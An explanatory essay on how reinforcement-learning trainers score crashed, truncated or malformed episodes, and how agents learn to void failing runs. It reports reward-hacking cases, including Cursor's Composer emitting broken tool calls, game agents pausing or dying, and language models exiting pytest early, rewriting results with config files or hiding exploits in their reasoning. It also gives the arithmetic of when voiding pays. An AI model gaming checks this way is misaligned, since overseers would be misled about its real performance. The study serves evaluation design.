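# Agents that void their own failing episodes, and how spoiled runs should be scored

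## How episodes end and what becomes of the spoiled ones

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by attempting tasks and receiving a number, the reward, for how well it did. Developers now train language models this way to write software, search the web and operate other programs, and they test the finished models on similar tasks. Some attempts can't be scored properly because the machine running the task crashes, a time limit cuts the attempt short, or the agent produces output that no program can read. Developers then have to decide how to count these attempts. Their decision affects what the agent learns, because if a ruined attempt counts for nothing, an agent that is about to fail does better by ruining the attempt.

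### An episode and its reward

An episode is one attempt at one task, from start to end; "run" and "rollout" mean the same. The term is older than language-model agents. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), which presented a software library for reinforcement learning, divided an agent's experience into episodes and defined the goal as maximizing the expected total reward per episode. Most of the problems described below arise because that average depends on which episodes are included.

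Suppose a coding agent has to repair a bug. The language model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The environment (here a sandboxed computer holding the code) executes the action and returns the output. This loop repeats until the agent submits its repair or reaches its limit on turns or text. Then a program runs unit tests, which are short checks of the code's behaviour. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to turn the test results into a reward. The reward can be the fraction of tests passed, or it can be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The examples here use the second.

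An agent's policy is its learned way of choosing actions. A language model's policy consists of the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the episode so far, and training changes these probabilities.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

A reward of 1 means little until one knows how hard the task was. A common method therefore has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The group's mean reward serves as the baseline. An episode's advantage is its reward minus the baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

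Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

A positive advantage makes the episode's actions more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose the coding agent tries a bug five times, passing three times and failing twice (the same results *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses as its example). Subtracting the baseline of 0.6 from each score and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.49 gives each pass an advantage of +0.82 and each failure −1.22. Some trainers leave out the division. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, trained coding agents without normalizing the advantage.

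*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in an episode receives the same advantage. In a successful run, a pointless detour therefore gets as much credit as the repair itself, and so does a botched command that the surrounding software recovered from.

The method also needs attempts in the same group to earn different rewards. If all five pass, or all five fail, every reward equals the baseline and the model learns nothing from the task. Pu and colleagues calculate that for a task the model solves one time in twenty, a group of 8 contains both outcomes only 34% of the time, and a group of 32 does so 81% of the time. A single spoiled episode can determine whether a group has mixed rewards. Suppose three attempts pass and a fourth crashes. If the crash is left out, the three remaining rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. If the crash is scored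 0, each pass gets a weight of +0.58 and the crashed run gets −1.73, the only negative weight in the group.

Masking an episode means giving it no weight in the training update. Trainers often mask parts of episodes. For example, Pu and colleagues mask the text that the environment returned, since the policy did not write it. When they mask a whole episode, they do it before scoring, so the group shrinks and only the remaining episodes set the baseline. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains web research agents, masks after scoring. A run that exceeds its limit on tokens or turns gets a reward of −0.2, which counts toward the group's mean and standard deviation, and the mask then removes the run's own tokens from the update. The masked run therefore still affects how the other runs in its group are scored. In either order, the update does not directly encourage or discourage anything the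 agent did in the masked episode.

### Four kinds of ending

An episode terminates when it reaches an ending that is part of the task. For example, a chess program wins or loses, or the coding agent submits its repair and the tests run.

An episode is truncated when a limit from outside the task ends it. Liu and colleagues cut their coding agent off after 100 turns or 131,072 tokens, whichever comes first. At that point the bug is still there and the agent could have kept working, but the limit keeps computing costs down.

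In a crash, the system running the episode stops. Pu and colleagues give the example of a worker process that dies because another episode on the same machine has used up the memory.

The last kind is malformed output that cannot be scored. An agent acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command or a search, usually in a strict format such as JSON. One missing comma can make the request unreadable, and if the software stops there, the episode has no answer to grade.

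A spoiled episode here is one that crashed, was cut off or came out malformed, so that its ordinary score is missing or, to varying degrees, in doubt. A truncated coding run often leaves half-edited files on which the tests can still run. Liu and colleagues keep the resulting grade, which is 0 for unfinished work.

Whether a malformed call ends an episode depends on the harness, the software that passes the model's text to its tools and returns the results. The harness in *SynPlanResearch-R1* at first returned the parsing error to the model and let it continue. This worked reasonably well for an 8-billion-parameter model, but a 4-billion-parameter model frequently collapsed after about 40 training steps and produced many invalid calls. The developers then made any invalid call end the episode as a format violation. Other harnesses accept more malformed calls than their users may realize.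 When Liu and colleagues tried 13 malformed turns on the training code of major public frameworks, most of the calls still ran.

The way an episode ends also doesn't establish who caused it. A worker process may die because of an infrastructure fault, meaning a failure of the surrounding machines or software that the agent did not cause, or because the agent wrote a program that used up all the memory. Deciding between the two is called attribution, and only some rules for spoiled episodes require it.

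### Why "done" became "terminated" and "truncated"

Reinforcement learning programmers ran into a simpler version of this problem years ago. OpenAI Gym reported the end of an episode with a single true-or-false value, "done", which meant only that the environment needed a reset. A separate field showed whether the task had ended or the run had been cut off. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, an explanation from the maintainers of Gym's successor library, Gymnasium, says most users treated the two cases as identical. In July 2022 the maintainers checked the top four search results for a tutorial on DQN, a standard learning algorithm, and found that one of them handled the difference correctly.

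The mistake corrupted training, because many algorithms add to each reward an estimate of the rewards still to come. That estimate should be zero after a real ending but not after an arbitrary cutoff. Version 0.26 of Gym therefore replaced "done" with two values, "terminated" and "truncated", and Gymnasium has kept them. The maintainers considered less disruptive designs, such as a "done" value that contained the extra information, but chose to break old code because it would otherwise have kept running incorrectly without raising an error.

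Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, illustrate the difference with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the last lap terminates the episode, the agent should drive flat out for the line, even on a course that would end in a crash just beyond it. If the last lap merely truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which costs some time and is safer. So the same cutoff teaches two styles of driving, depending on what the trainer takes it to mean. (A time limit that is part of the task counts as termination. The Farama Foundation adds that the agent should then be able to see how much time remains.)

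Newer libraries, such as *Jaxnasium* (2026), follow the same convention. Neither value was designed for the other two kinds of ending, a dead process and an unreadable tool call. The interface has no separate flag for them, so each developer has to improvise.

### Three rules for a spoiled episode

The improvisations come down to three rules, alone or in combination.

- The discard rule annuls the spoiled episode, leaving it out of the training update or the average, with or without a rerun.
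- The failure rule gives the spoiled episode the score of a failure, or a worse one.
- The estimate rule credits the spoiled episode with an estimate of what it would have earned had it gone on.

We can compare the rules using the earlier example of five attempts at one bug. Three pass, one fails, and the fifth crashes before the tests run. For the estimate rule, we assume the crashed run had a 30% chance of passing.

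| Rule | Score of the crashed run | Baseline | Advantage of the crashed run | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of the failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | none | 0.75 | none | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Failure | 0 | 0.60 | −1.22 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| Estimate | 0.3 | 0.66 | −0.84 | +0.80 | −1.55 |

The run that failed in the ordinary way is the same in every row, but its penalty varies by almost half. The penalty is largest under the discard rule, which leaves that run as the only poor result in the group.

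All three rules are in use. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) applies the discard rule broadly, masking episodes with server errors and those with format errors, on a principle called "filtering over attribution". Liu and colleagues apply the failure rule and grade it by severity. A malformed call or a response cut off in mid-sentence scores −1, while a run that exhausts its turns keeps its 0, because they consider only the latter a real attempt. If the fifth run in the group above scores −1, its advantage falls to −1.75 and the ordinary failure's penalty shrinks to −0.50. Pu and colleagues use a milder penalty when training on software repair, giving −0.2 for a crash, a timeout or a missing patch and 0 for a patch that fails its tests. Gymnasium's "truncated" value makes the estimate rule possible.

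The same choice arises in testing, where it affects an average score instead of a training update. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), combines two of the rules. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* counts an answer in the wrong format as incorrect and keeps it in the average, but excludes a sample if the scoring software fails on it. If four samples produce one right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one garbled verdict from the grading model, Inspect leaves out the last two and reports an accuracy of 0.5.

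### Voiding and stopping openly

An agent voids its episode when it causes the episode to be spoiled or ended because doing so earns more reward than continuing. Cursor's coding model Composer is a recorded case. The agent doesn't need a plan or anything like an intention to cheat. If episodes with broken tool calls escape the penalty that failed episodes receive, training can favour broken calls on hard tasks.

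Agents also stop early without voiding the episode, by declining a task, reporting that they cannot finish it, or answering "I don't know". The designers offered these options and gave them scores. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for factual questions, scoring a correct answer +1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −1. When everything except a correct answer scored −1, an honest "I don't know" scored the same as a fabricated answer, and admissions fell to almost none during training. On one set of questions with search results supplied, a model trained under this two-score scheme got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. The same model trained under the three-score scheme got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and admitted ignorance on the remaining 24%.

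The scores designers choose determine when an agent should stop rather than answer. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) work out in *TIAR* that if a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0, an agent with probability p of answering correctly expects 2p − 1 from trying, so it should abstain whenever p is below one half. Changing the score for abstaining changes behaviour. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a small model answering medical multiple-choice questions never abstained when abstaining scored −0.5 and always abstained when it scored 0.3.

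In that last result, the score for answering "I don't know" was badly set, and the model was useless at that setting. But the designers had chosen the score themselves and could see its effect in the model's "I don't know" answers. A broken tool call that removes an episode from the average also gives that episode an implicit score, usually one that nobody chose, and in the logs it can look like any other malfunction.

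## Recorded cases of agents escaping a bad result

Agents have escaped bad results in three ways. In some cases the run didn't count. In others it ended or stalled before the agent could lose anything more. In the rest, the scoring software recorded an early end as a success. The evidence is uneven, ranging from a short passage on a company's website to experiments on several models.

### The run did not count

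Cursor makes a code editor in which its language model, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer on its customers' sessions. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from its use, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests the result before releasing it. One cycle takes about five hours.

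When Cursor trained Composer, the training software at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward on those tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as negative examples.

Under a discard rule, each failure with a working tool call makes working calls a little less likely on similar tasks. Some of the lost probability shifts to broken calls, which no update ever discourages. On easy tasks, working calls succeed, so they become more likely and broken calls become less likely.

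Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not want) is harder to get away with on real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving. That is plausible in general, but users' reactions couldn't help here. A user whose request failed because of a broken tool call may well have complained, but the software discarded any complaint along with the example.

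In the second incident, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, which Jackson and colleagues don't specify, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function. Nothing broke in these sessions, and asking a question is a legitimate action, so this case is closer to the medical question-answering model's badly scored "I don't know" than to a broken tool call.

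Neither story comes with much evidence. Jackson and colleagues give no rates for broken calls before or after the fix, no dates for the incidents, and no comparison between copies of Composer trained with and without the discard rule. Other explanations are therefore possible. The smaller model in *SynPlanResearch-R1* also collapsed into malformed calls, which its developers attributed to unstable training. A penalty on broken calls should reduce them whatever the cause, so the success of Cursor's fix is weak evidence about why they appeared. The better evidence is that the calls clustered on tasks Composer was likely to fail, which a general collapse would not explain, though this is also the claim that most needs numbers.

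There is better-controlled evidence on a related case, answers that run over a length limit. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares several ways of masking such answers while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The developers worried that scoring cut-off answers as zero would teach the model to write shorter answers rather than more accurate ones. Masking did slow the shortening. Under one variant, Adv-Mask-Before, the share of cut-off answers rose while accuracy on the finished answers kept improving. Those trends would appear together if the model were letting hard problems run past the limit, but also if it were reasoning at greater length and getting more answers right.

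*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a similar effect in coding models. The more of the cut-off answers the trainers masked, the faster outputs grew toward the limit, though masking 30% of them produced about the same growth as masking them all. With full masking, performance rose quickly at first and then declined. *Part I* (2025), a study of training methods for reasoning models, did not find a consistent effect on length. Masking lengthened answers when the limit was 20,000 tokens but shortened them when it was 8,000. If the models had simply learned to escape bad results by running over the limit, answers should have grown longer in both cases.

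### The run ended before further losses

The older cases come from games. A program from 2013 played Nintendo games by trying many sequences of button presses from a saved copy of the game and keeping whichever led to the best-looking results. It judged results by numbers in the console's memory that had tended to rise while a person played. The program played Tetris very badly. With the screen nearly full, it paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it, and left it paused. No good plan was coming, but the pause prevented a loss. In Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles, the program paused for about a thousand frames until one of its randomly generated plans looked promising, then resumed and killed three monsters.

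In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied an agent that gave up lives to its own advantage. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player flees a coyote and collects birdseed. The agent learned to die at a precise moment on level 1, which made it repeat part of that level. It earned more points there than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. By dying, the agent avoided a low-scoring stretch of the game rather than a loss, and the extra points were worth more than the life. Saunders and colleagues credit the discovery to a 2016 paper by Marc Bellemare and colleagues.

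Saunders and colleagues tried to stop the agent from getting itself killed on level 1. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched the game and blocked any action that was about to kill it there. A classifier trained to imitate that person then took over. Deaths stayed rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way to die. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote, in a position that presumably looked unlike anything the classifier had learned to block. The death rate climbed almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled training frames and retrained the classifier, which cut the average rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001. Blocking one way to die had not changed the fact that dying increased the agent's reward, so an agent that kept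 exploring had a reason to find another.

In separate runs, the researchers left the deaths unblocked but penalized the agent for them by far more than the highest score any agent had reached. Deaths became much rarer but never stopped. The agent no longer gained by dying, so the remaining deaths need a different explanation. In Pong, where the same pattern appeared, the researchers found that the agent periodically forgot how bad the penalized outcome was and had to relearn it. Even when an agent clearly causes an episode to end, it may therefore have done so by mistake.

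*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by repeatedly keeping and varying the high scorers. In one, an agent playing the Atari game Q\*bert learned to lure an enemy into jumping off the platform with it, which earned points for the kill. Because of a bug, the game did not count the agent's death as a lost life, so the agent could repeat the trick until the run reached its cap of 100,000 frames.

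The same collection includes a case in which the agent's opponents crashed. In 1997, students in an artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose move encoding let it play extremely far from the existing pieces. It won many matches by making such a move right away. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

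The tournament penalized whichever program stopped working, which rewarded the player that had caused the fault. If the organizers had annulled crashed matches instead, the distant move would have won nothing, but it would still have been worth playing in a lost position to avoid the loss.

### The early end passed for a success

Some scoring software treats missing results as good ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a system that evolved repairs for faulty programs and scored each candidate by how closely its output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the text files, and without them the scoring function gave every candidate full marks.

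In another anecdote, a researcher named Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant in isolation and eliminated any that copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying during the test, so they passed. When Ofria varied the inputs, the programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, which gave them a fair chance of passing.

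*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by the researcher Jakob Foerster of agents learning to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents ran outside the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over their units and fought the battle, and the agents collected the reward. Because rewards were rising, the team had assumed the agents were getting better at fighting. The team changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over.

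The most detailed experiments on early exits come from Meta and Duke University. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models (Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B) on 1,461 hard competitive programming problems and held back 163 for testing. A response earned 4 points for passing the tests, provided it contained a complete reasoning section, and up to 1 more for correct formatting.

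The evaluator that set this reward was deliberately lenient. It ran each submission under pytest, a standard Python testing program, and let the submission end the tests with a signal of success before they recorded any failure. Two other known exploits worked: returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and adding a configuration file that rewrites failed results as passes. The researchers used a strict evaluator only for auditing. It called the submitted function directly in a separate process and compared its output with the right answer. It scored a program that quit early as a failure because the program returned nothing valid.

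Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a confirmed exploit if it contained one of the three mechanisms, passed the lenient evaluator, and failed the strict one. They checked 400 such submissions by hand, half of them early exits, and agreed with the label every time.

In one of the two setups, the prompt told the models about all three exploits, with instructions that ranged from asking the models to use them to forbidding it. Passes under the lenient evaluator rose in all four models while passes under the strict one stayed near zero, so nearly all of the apparent progress was false. Early exit was the main exploit. Forbidding the exploits delayed them and made them somewhat less common, but did not prevent them.

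In the other set, the prompt mentioned no exploits, but the models had trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents that described the exploits and condemned them as misaligned behaviour. The gap between the two evaluators reappeared in every model. Gemma and Llama favoured early exit, and Gemma's submissions usually contained nothing else. The larger Qwen model favoured the configuration file, and the smaller one adopted early exit later and less often. The strict evaluator also had a weakness, since the Qwen models passed it mainly by writing the expected test answers into the program.

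Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built a similar environment with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They altered the tests for 103 coding problems so that the expected answers were wrong, which made an honest solution almost certain to fail. The prompt contained hints about two ways to avoid failing, which were exiting before the tests ran and writing the expected answers into the code. In some training runs, the model did not discover that these methods earned reward. In the runs where it did, it was exploiting the tests nearly 100% of the time by the end, though this figure combines the two methods.

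A model can also learn to exit early without being rewarded for it. Hu and colleagues took models that had not been trained to use exploits and showed them five of the trained Gemma's passing solutions to other problems, presented as a teammate's work. Gemini 3.1 Pro then produced confirmed exploits in 28% of its submissions, Claude Opus 4.7 in about 15% and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. The configuration-file exploit spread much more readily, reaching 73% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest that a configuration file looks like an ordinary part of a test setup, whereas a bare exit has no visible connection to the problem. When they passed solutions along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents on hard problems, later agents hid the exit in normal-looking code and added comments to justify it. Qwen3-235B used exploits in 12% of its submissions after seeing Gemma's solutions and in 67% after seeing those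 from the end of the chain.

### Learning and intention

Selection on results is enough to produce most of these behaviours. The network in the tic-tac-toe tournament took in a board and output a move. It had no information about its opponents' memory, and the evolutionary process kept it because it won. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about agents that played the dungeon game NetHack by staying on the early levels and killing monsters for points. They write that these agents did not know the behaviour was undesirable.

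Jackson and colleagues describe Composer in stronger terms, saying it "figured out" that it could avoid a negative reward by "deliberately" emitting a broken call. They may be right, but they publish no reasoning transcripts, and ordinary reinforcement of accidental errors would have produced the same evidence.

Unlike evolved networks, language models may have learned about an exploit before any reward favours it. Hu and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving copies of Gemma and the larger Qwen model the reward training without the synthetic documents. These copies rarely passed even the lenient evaluator. In that setting, at least, reward training strengthened what the models had already learned about the exploit and did little to help them discover it.

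A model's reasoning doesn't settle whether it intended an exploit, because much the same exploit can come with opposite explanations depending on how the model learned of it. Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the reasoning attached to each confirmed exploit acknowledged it, hid it or passed it off as legitimate. Among the models that had learned of the exploits from training documents, Gemma's reasoning hid the exploit in every case and Llama's in 99.6%, while the two Qwen models hid or disguised it about 30% of the time. When Gemma had learned of the exploits from its prompt, its reasoning acknowledged them at least 88% of the time, even when using them was prohibited.

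They also questioned the smaller Qwen model before and after training it under a prompt saying that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such exploits. When asked about code in general, both versions correctly identified early exit as cheating. When asked about starting its own solution with an early exit, the model sometimes answered that this would prevent cheating, and it gave that answer more often after training. So the model had not forgotten what an early exit does, but neither the reasoning text nor the questionnaire can establish whether it drew on anything like that knowledge when it wrote one.

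Whether a model is told that an exploit is acceptable may affect more than its score. Jose and Stastny ran further tests on their models, including one of whether a model would frame a human colleague for its own benefit. Models that had learned to exploit the coding tests behaved worse on these further tests than models that had not. But if the training prompt had described the exploits as acceptable, models that learned to use them behaved about as well as models that had never learned them.

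## When spoiling a run pays

An agent gains by voiding its episode when the scoring rule gives a spoiled run a higher reward than the agent can expect from continuing. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the expected reward from continuing is p, the agent's chance of success, so voiding is better whenever the reward for a spoiled run, V, is greater than p. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a study of when language models should abandon a line of reasoning, uses a similar comparison, in which the model stops once the value of its current position drops below a threshold. With rewards of 0 and 1, that value is the probability of success from that position, provided that training adds no penalty for drifting from the original model. The designers choose the threshold in that study, but for a spoiled run the scoring rule sets it, often without anyone having worked it out.

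Except where a source appears by name, the calculations below are original and follow from these definitions.

Suppose an agent is partway through repairing a bug. Attempts at this bug succeed 50% of the time on average, but this one has gone badly and now has a 10% chance of succeeding.

| Rule | Worth of a spoiled run | Worth of going on | Gain from voiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
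| Failure | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Estimate, if exact | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A discarded run gets no score, but its value here is 0.5 because discarding makes a run that was about to fail count as an average one. If a tester reruns it, the agent trades its 0.1 chance of success for a fresh attempt that succeeds half the time. If a trainer leaves it out without a rerun, it has no weight in the update, just like an episode whose reward exactly equals the baseline.

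Under the failure rule, an agent that voids a run gives up its remaining chance of success. If it has no chance left, it loses nothing by voiding, which is one reason to score a crash below an ordinary failure. Under the estimate rule, voiding doesn't change the agent's expected score if the estimate is exact, but if the estimate is 0.05 too high, voiding raises the expected score by 0.05.

### Discarding without a rerun

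When a trainer masks voided episodes, voiding always has an advantage of zero. Continuing has an average advantage of p − b, where p is the chance of success and b is the baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this advantage but not its sign. Training therefore shifts probability from continuing to voiding whenever p is below b.

Whether an agent gains by voiding an episode depends largely on which episodes the baseline averages over. In GRPO, the baseline covers attempts at the same task. If every attempt at a hard task has a 0.1 chance of success, the baseline is also about 0.1 and voiding gains nothing on average. The agent gains only by voiding attempts that are going worse than others at the same task, for example because it started by editing the wrong file. If one baseline covers many tasks, every attempt at a hard task has an expected score below it, so the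 agent gains by voiding from the first step. Training on customers' sessions, as Jackson and colleagues did with Composer, may be closer to the second case, since a customer's request normally gets one attempt.

Voiding can also change the baseline. Suppose that after a few steps, attempts at one bug fall into five equally common kinds, with success rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. While the agent finishes every run, the baseline is 0.5, so the agent learns to void the two worst kinds. If the baseline includes only valid runs, it then rises to 0.7. The 0.5 runs are now below average, so the agent learns to void those too, and the process repeats.

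| Kinds of run the agent still finishes | Baseline over valid runs | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| 0.7, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

By the end, the agent voids four out of five attempts, including those with a 70% chance of success. A developer who watches only the average reward of valid runs sees it rise from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the agent repairs almost two thirds fewer bugs.

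The outcome is much milder if voided runs stay in the baseline as zeros, even though the trainer still masks them. The agent again starts by voiding the 0.1 and 0.3 runs. The baseline is now (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.42. The 0.5 runs are above that, so the agent keeps finishing them and voids no others. Successes per attempt fall from 0.50 to 0.42.

Real training would unravel less neatly. The example keeps the agent's skill fixed, whereas a real agent also gets better at the task. Voiding also reduces the amount of training data. Pu and colleagues calculate that a group of n attempts with success chance p contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For groups of eight and an average chance of 0.5, that is 99%. In the last row of the table, each attempt has a 0.18 chance of succeeding, a 0.02 chance of failing and a 0.8 chance of ending in a void. Extending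 the formula to allow for voids lowers the probability to 11%. The agent learns nothing from the other groups, which slows the last stages of unravelling but also leaves it little to learn from once it voids most of its attempts.

### One group under three treatments

A group of eight attempts, with two successes, four failures and two voids, illustrates why the order of masking and scoring matters. Pu and colleagues show that in a group of n scored runs with k successes, each success has an advantage of √((n − k)/k) and each failure has an advantage of −√(k/(n − k)).

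| Treatment of the two voids | Baseline | Each success | Each failure | Each void |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them, then compute advantages | 0.33 | +1.41 | −0.71 | none |
| Score them 0, then mask them | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 | none |
| Score them 0 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

If the trainer drops the voids before computing advantages, the advantages of the six finished runs add up to zero. The average finished run therefore does exactly as well as a void, however many runs the agent has already voided. In this group, the agent gains by voiding any run with less than a 0.33 chance of success. Unless the remaining kinds of run are all equally good, some are always below average, so the agent has a reason to void those too, and the unravelling continues.

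If the trainer scores the voids and then masks them, the finished runs have an average advantage of +0.19, so finishing is better than voiding for a typical run. Voiding is then the better choice only when the chance of success is below 0.25, and each further void lowers that threshold. If the trainer leaves the voids in as failures, a void has the same advantage as an ordinary failure, so continuing is better whenever the run has any chance of success.

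Pu and colleagues drop faulty runs before scoring because a zero for a server's mistake would distort the group's mean and standard deviation. That is a good reason if the server was at fault, but if the agent caused the fault, dropping the run before scoring gives the agent the largest gain of the three orders.

### Discarding with a rerun

Testers often run a spoiled episode again until they get a valid result. The reported score is then

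score = successes / valid runs

The formula gives the right answer if spoiled runs would have succeeded as often as the others. An agent that chooses which runs to spoil breaks that condition. Suppose half its runs have a 0.9 chance of success and half have a 0.1 chance, so its true score is 0.5. If it voids every run with a 0.1 chance, only the others count, and the tester reports 0.9. Apart from the higher score, the only sign of the voiding is that the test takes twice as many attempts.

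Limiting reruns reduces the distortion, as long as the last attempt counts however it ends. With one rerun per task, the agent keeps a good first run and replaces a bad one with an average attempt, so it scores ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7. Two reruns give 0.8 and three give 0.85, so most of the inflation comes from the first few reruns.

*Knowing When to Quit* shows how much a real model's results can change this way, although its model stops openly and the researchers count the stops. On a set of olympiad problems, a Qwen model answered 43% correctly when it had to finish every attempt. When it abandoned the least promising 90% of attempts, it got 91% of the rest right, or about 9 correct answers per 100 problems. A tester who mistook the abandoned attempts for crashes and left them out would report 91%.

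Testers can also try to catch voids. Suppose a tester catches a share d of them, scores those as zero and reruns the rest. A void is then worth (1 − d)V on average, so it stops paying once

d ≥ 1 − p/V

For the run with a 0.1 chance and an average of 0.5, the tester has to catch at least 80% of voids. This figure doesn't change if the agent can void its reruns too, because at 80% detection a further void gains nothing on average. It does change with the agent's prospects. For a run with a 0.3 chance, catching 40% is enough, while a run with a 0.02 chance requires 96%. Detection thus has to be nearly perfect for the runs an agent is surest to lose. (A score below zero for caught voids would lower the requirement.)

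The same formula applies to masking in training, with the baseline in place of V. At the end of the unravelling example, where the baseline is 0.9, the trainer would have to catch 89% of voids to deter them in the worst runs and 22% to deter them in the 0.7 runs. Voiding is easier to deter before the baseline has climbed.

### When each step has a cost

In these examples, a failed run scores 0, the lowest possible score. But many reward schemes subtract points for each step so that the agent doesn't waste time. A failed run can then score below zero, so the agent can do better by crashing if a crash scores zero.

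Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.02 for each step, and it needs 20 more steps to finish a run with a 0.1 chance of success. The expected return from continuing is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. If a crash ends the run with no further reward or penalty, the return from crashing is 0, so the agent gains 0.3 by crashing. Continuing would be better only if the chance of success were above 0.4.

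This is more lenient than the failure rule, because an ordinary failure would have lost another 0.4 in step penalties. The trainer may confuse the two because the crashed run gets no reward for success. To make a crash as bad as a failure, the trainer has to apply the penalties for the steps the agent avoided. The crash is then worth −0.4, and continuing is better by 0.1. If the step penalty reflects a real expense, the developer may want the agent to give up at this point, but an explicit way to stop would allow that without being mistaken for a malfunction.

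Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general result of this kind for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no further action. They prove that every policy has the same value as it would if death led to a permanent state with zero reward. This holds even if nobody assigns a reward to death, because a missing outcome adds nothing to the expected reward.

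Leaving an outcome out of a sum has the same effect as giving it a value of zero, whereas the discard rule in effect gives it the average value of the remaining outcomes. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.6, fails with probability 0.3 and kills the agent with probability 0.1, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The sum, which omits death, is 0.6. The discard rule divides this by 0.9, the probability that the run produces a result, which gives 0.67.

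Whether zero is a good or bad result depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, as long as it has something to gain by living. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. Shifting the range of rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best. In the usual setting, where the probabilities add up to 1, this shift would not affect the agent's choices.

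In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that treating the shortfall as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural as treating it as death. Spoiled runs are similarly ambiguous. A crash may mean that the agent achieved nothing, as the failure rule assumes, or that its result is unknown, as the estimate rule assumes.

The implicit zero reward after an episode ends also causes problems in practice. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined agents that learn by imitating an expert. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent is rewarded for actions that resemble the expert's. The end of an episode is modeled as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. Earlier algorithms implicitly gave this state a reward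 of zero.

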